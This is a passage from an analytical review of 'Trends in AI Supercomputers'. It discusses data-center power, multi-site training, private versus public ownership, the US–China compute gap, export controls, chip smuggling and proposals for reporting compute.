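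SpaceXAI has done the most to avoid the wait. Mobile gas turbines appear to have supplied most of Colossus's electricity while Grok 4 was training. Elon Musk has since bought APR Energy for an estimated $1 billion (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company*). The company's trailer-mounted gas and diesel turbines can generate more than 1 GW, about enough for Colossus 2 in mid-2026.

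The Grok 4 estimate helps explain why companies accept the cost of private power. If electricity makes up 5–13% of the cost of a training run, doubling its price adds 5–13% to the total. Leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips idle for a year waiting for a grid connection would probably cost far more. High electricity prices are therefore unlikely to stop construction, although a shortage of turbines or a refused permit still could.

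Later work at Epoch AI also treats power as a smaller obstacle than the paper did. In a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and colleagues argue that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think. Construction figures from 2026 support them. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) identified 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction that should add more than 24 GW in 2027. They think the main shortage could move from power to chips. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, forecast 43 GW of new capacity in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner considered that too aggressive and expected about 25 GW, which would still be close to the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need at full load.

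These figures describe the industry's total supply, while the paper's projection concerns one site. The 40 campuses average about 600 MW each. Morales's article gives a similar average for 93 large AI sites, with a combined projected capacity of around 50 GW. Companies are finding a great deal of power, but mostly at sites that each supply well under a gigawatt. The paper's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about how large one campus can become than about how much computing power the industry can add.

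### Training across several sites

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" predicted that developers would respond to power limits by splitting training runs across several locations, so that each needs only part of the power. In the usual approach, each site trains on its own share of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes to the model over long-distance links. If this became normal, a company's total computing power would be a better measure of what it could train than the size of its largest machine, and outsiders would find training runs harder to monitor.

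In an October 2025 report for Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov described a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would need a little over 800 MW, and only a few sites had that much by late 2026. In November of that year, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW.

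Sevilla and Troynikov therefore agree with the paper that several sites could supply the power for such a run. They disagree on timing and think developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites before turning to decentralised training. The plans for 2028 fit that order, because several companies are expanding single campuses towards 2 GW.

OpenAI's Stargate project may reach the paper's projected 9 GW a year early, but across several sites. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that Stargate's American sites would exceed 9 GW in total by 2029. At the time, the Abilene site had 0.3 GW in operation and six others were under construction. OpenAI could use several sites for one training run, or divide them between separate runs and serving its users.

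## Who owns the machines and what the authors concluded for governance

Companies own every site that has held the record for computing power since Colossus. In 2019, governments and universities still had most of the capacity that Pilz and colleagues counted. The authors classed a machine as private if a company owned it and as public if a government body or university did. They called it public/private if it had owners from both sectors, or if a government provided more than 25% of the funding for a private project.

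The private share of the dataset's total 16-bit performance rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to about 15%, which leaves roughly 5% for the mixed group in 2025. The private share in 2025 was about 85% when measured by each machine's best speed in any format.

The largest machines followed the same pattern. The performance of leading company systems grew by 2.7× a year (90% interval 2.5–2.9×), while that of leading public systems grew by 1.9× (1.6–2.2×). If the true growth rates were equal, a difference this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.022). Over six years, the difference in growth rates compounds to a factor of about eight. Public systems started out larger, but by March 2025 the most powerful one, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had only 22% of Colossus's performance.

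Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to the commercial value of AI. Products built on models such as GPT-3 attracted investment, which paid for larger machines and better models, and these attracted more users and investment. El Capitan cost $600 million and Colossus an estimated $7 billion. Governments also tend to build only a few research machines, while a large technology company may build dozens to train models and serve users.

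### Whether the data understates the shift

Because companies disclose less than governments do, the true private share in 2025 was probably above 80%. For example, if the dataset covered half of public capacity but only 15% of private capacity, the private share would be about 95%, excluding machines with mixed ownership.

The authors suggest that their data may also understate the shift itself, but this is less certain. The same correction would raise the 2019 private share from 40% to 69%, making the increase smaller in percentage points. Private capacity grew about eight times as much as public capacity with or without the correction. The data understates that change only if companies became more secretive relative to governments between 2019 and 2025.

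Some organizations use clusters they don't own. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the original Colossus and Anthropic as its user. Universities and government agencies can also rent privately owned machines through cloud services, so the public sector's share of use may be higher than its share of ownership.

### How far ahead the United States was in 2025

About 75% of the performance in the dataset was in the United States in March 2025, and about 15% was in China. These shares describe where the machines are, and a machine in the United States can have a foreign owner and foreign customers. Pilz and colleagues nevertheless write at one point in their web summary that the United States owns 75%.

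The size of the American lead depends on how performance is measured.

| Measure, March 2025 | United States | China | European Union | US ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance (FLOP/s) | 9.1 × 10^20 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 5.6 × 10^19 | 4.8 |
| H100-equivalents (best speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits) | 850,000 | 110,000 | 50,000 | 7.7 |

The paper's text puts US performance at "almost 9 times" China's, which matches neither ratio. Rounding can't explain the difference, since totals that round to the table's figures would give a ratio of at most 8.1.

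As with Frontier, a machine with no faster 8-bit speed on record counts for half as much in these H100-equivalents as it would at 16 bits. China's total would be about 190,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits instead of 110,000. Some chips in China may gain nothing from 8-bit arithmetic, but Chinese owners also often publish a performance figure without giving the precision or the type of chip. Part of the wider gap may therefore come from missing data, so the 16-bit ratio is safer to use.

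China's share was about 20% at the start of 2019 and peaked at about 40% at the start of 2022. The authors are unsure whether the peak was real or resulted from their low coverage. Coverage of China was steady, at 12% in 2021 and 13% in 2022, so the peak probably doesn't reflect an unusually thorough search for Chinese machines, though missing American ones could still have produced it.

China's share also depends heavily on whether one machine, Sunway OceanLight, is counted. It accounted for almost a third of the dataset's Chinese performance at the end of 2021, but its processors may not qualify as AI chips. Without it, China's share at the peak would have been about 31%.

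### Why the authors expected the lead to last

Pilz and colleagues concluded that the United States would probably keep its lead for at least another six years, until about 2031. They judged this from the country's position in the industry rather than calculating it from a growth trend.

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" argues that the American lead in AI computing arose because the computing moved to companies, the largest of which were American. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the world's cloud market in 2019. American companies had helped develop 338 of the 476 notable AI models in Epoch AI's records and had trained 18 of the 25 largest. The United States also dominated the design of AI chips and several inputs needed to make them, so its government could restrict what rivals bought.

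The authors named several threats to the American lead. The United States might not add power plants fast enough. France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were investing in their own AI infrastructure, although most of their projects were small and the US government could withhold the chips. China was also investing heavily, but it had to rely on weaker American chips or domestic ones, and it lacked the lithography machines needed to make better chips.

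China's clearest advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of Chinese power generation that could help narrow the gap with the US. How much it helps depends on how efficiently Chinese data centers use the power.

### The gap in late 2026

Newer data supports the forecast so far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI traced the chips through customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. China received about 18% of the chips by number, but many were less powerful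 models.

These figures are a better guide to national totals than the 2025 dataset because they don't depend on owners announcing their machines. But they show where chips arrived, not who owns them. Epoch AI estimated that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies.

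The gap between the largest Chinese and US sites is even wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimated its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's. Using Epoch AI's late-November estimate for Colossus 2, the figure would be 5.5%. They also found two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

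Horinger also shows why cheap power doesn't make up for weaker chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's IT power at 170 MW, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.85 kilowatts at Colossus 2 in June 2026. Horinger uses roughly two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing power, which offsets part of China's advantage in supply. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta plans to have 3.7 million at Hyperion.

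China's domestic chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as NVIDIA and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of NVIDIA's in 2026. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

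### Changes in export policy

The forecast relied partly on American export controls, which have changed repeatedly since the paper appeared. Those controls included the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 rule that set licensing conditions for chip exports worldwide. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The US then loosened its policy towards China. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the US government announced in December 2025 that it would allow exports of some advanced chips to China, including NVIDIA's H200. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that the company was starting up H200 production for Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026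 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again with a rule meant to stop customers from avoiding them by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The year before, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, used NVIDIA chips there and planned to take the finished models home.

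According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, too few to qualify for the authors' dataset in March 2025.

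The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those to qualifying American-owned customers. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Framework.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, shows how much the lead depends on such decisions. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

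| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows strongly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict controls on rental, smuggling and H200 exports | 12 | 5 | 17 |

The United States stays ahead in every case, as Pilz and colleagues expected, but its lead in 2030 ranges from 3× to 17×. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two extremes is most likely.

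### Smuggled and rented chips

Both the paper's figures and the newer ones probably undercount the computing power available to Chinese companies. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024, and owners of such chips have reason not to disclose them. Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate is about a third of the country's computing power, and counting it would raise the Chinese share of world ownership from just over 5% to nearly 8%. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data in April 2026.

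Trade records contain further signs of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Mismatched trade statistics can have innocent causes, but criminal cases also suggest smuggling. American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips because they cover only six months of records.

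Epoch AI's smuggling estimate doesn't include chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented capacity and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This total is more useful than the number of chips in China for judging what Chinese developers can train, although the range is wide.

### Academic access and government visibility

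Pilz and colleagues raise two governance concerns about the growth of private ownership. One is that academic researchers are losing access to the most powerful machines. The paper cites a 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Academics have also independently evaluated AI systems, which is harder if they can work only with smaller models. They can rent chips, but renting more than a few thousand can be too expensive even for a short time. The authors propose no remedy, such as a public cluster or subsidised rental.

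They also worry that governments know less about AI development when companies lead it. Companies often publish less about their research, so officials may struggle to follow advances in what models can do. Officials also lack data on their own country's computing power, which makes it harder to plan a national strategy.

The authors say governments could improve visibility by requiring companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure. Governments could also gather intelligence on other countries' computing power, which might make future international agreements on AI easier to verify.

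The paper presents both ideas as possibilities and doesn't recommend a law, set a reporting threshold, name a responsible agency or discuss the costs. For both, it cites *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024), which Heim and Pilz helped write and Sanders did not. As a joint paper, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is therefore weak evidence that Sanders personally favours mandatory reporting.

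### How much reporting would reveal

Cloud rental limits what governments could learn from owners' reports. Officials could learn the size of Colossus from a SpaceXAI report, but they would also need to know that Anthropic uses it. ChinaTalk argues that to enforce its existing export rules, the United States needs a "know your customer" scheme, in which cloud companies check who is renting their chips. Pilz and colleagues note that a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who can use it, but their reporting option covers only infrastructure.

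A developer could avoid a rule about single machines by splitting a training run among smaller ones, but the report of total infrastructure that the authors propose would still include them all. The November 2026 export rule deals with the same problem by adding together data centers that share work over a network.

Satellite tracking could replace some reporting, especially in countries that wouldn't cooperate. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye excluded one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. In another group they saw blurred fan blades and apparent water vapour above a tower, signs that the equipment was running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

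The estimate has a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a nearly fourfold range. If a treaty limited each site to 100,000, this estimate couldn't establish whether Horinger complied. Satellite images also reveal little about who uses a site or for what. Inspectors can use them to decide where to look and to find large undeclared sites, but verifying an exact limit would probably also require company records or inspections.

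### Whether any rule requires reporting

The United States came close to requiring such reports in 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to collect information on large computing clusters, and in September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports. The proposal covered clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity above 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits or 100,000 at 16 bits. The Meta cluster that led the paper's ranking in June 2024 was well below that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalised the rule.

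No federal rule in force in late 2026 appears to have replaced it. The November 2026 export rule requires exporters to report some shipments to American-owned customers in the five added countries, but it doesn't create a general register of clusters in the United States or abroad.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. This requirement applies to models, not to the machines used to train them. Separate EU energy rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy and water use, but not how many AI chips they contain, so officials cannot tell from these reports how much AI computing power a data center has.
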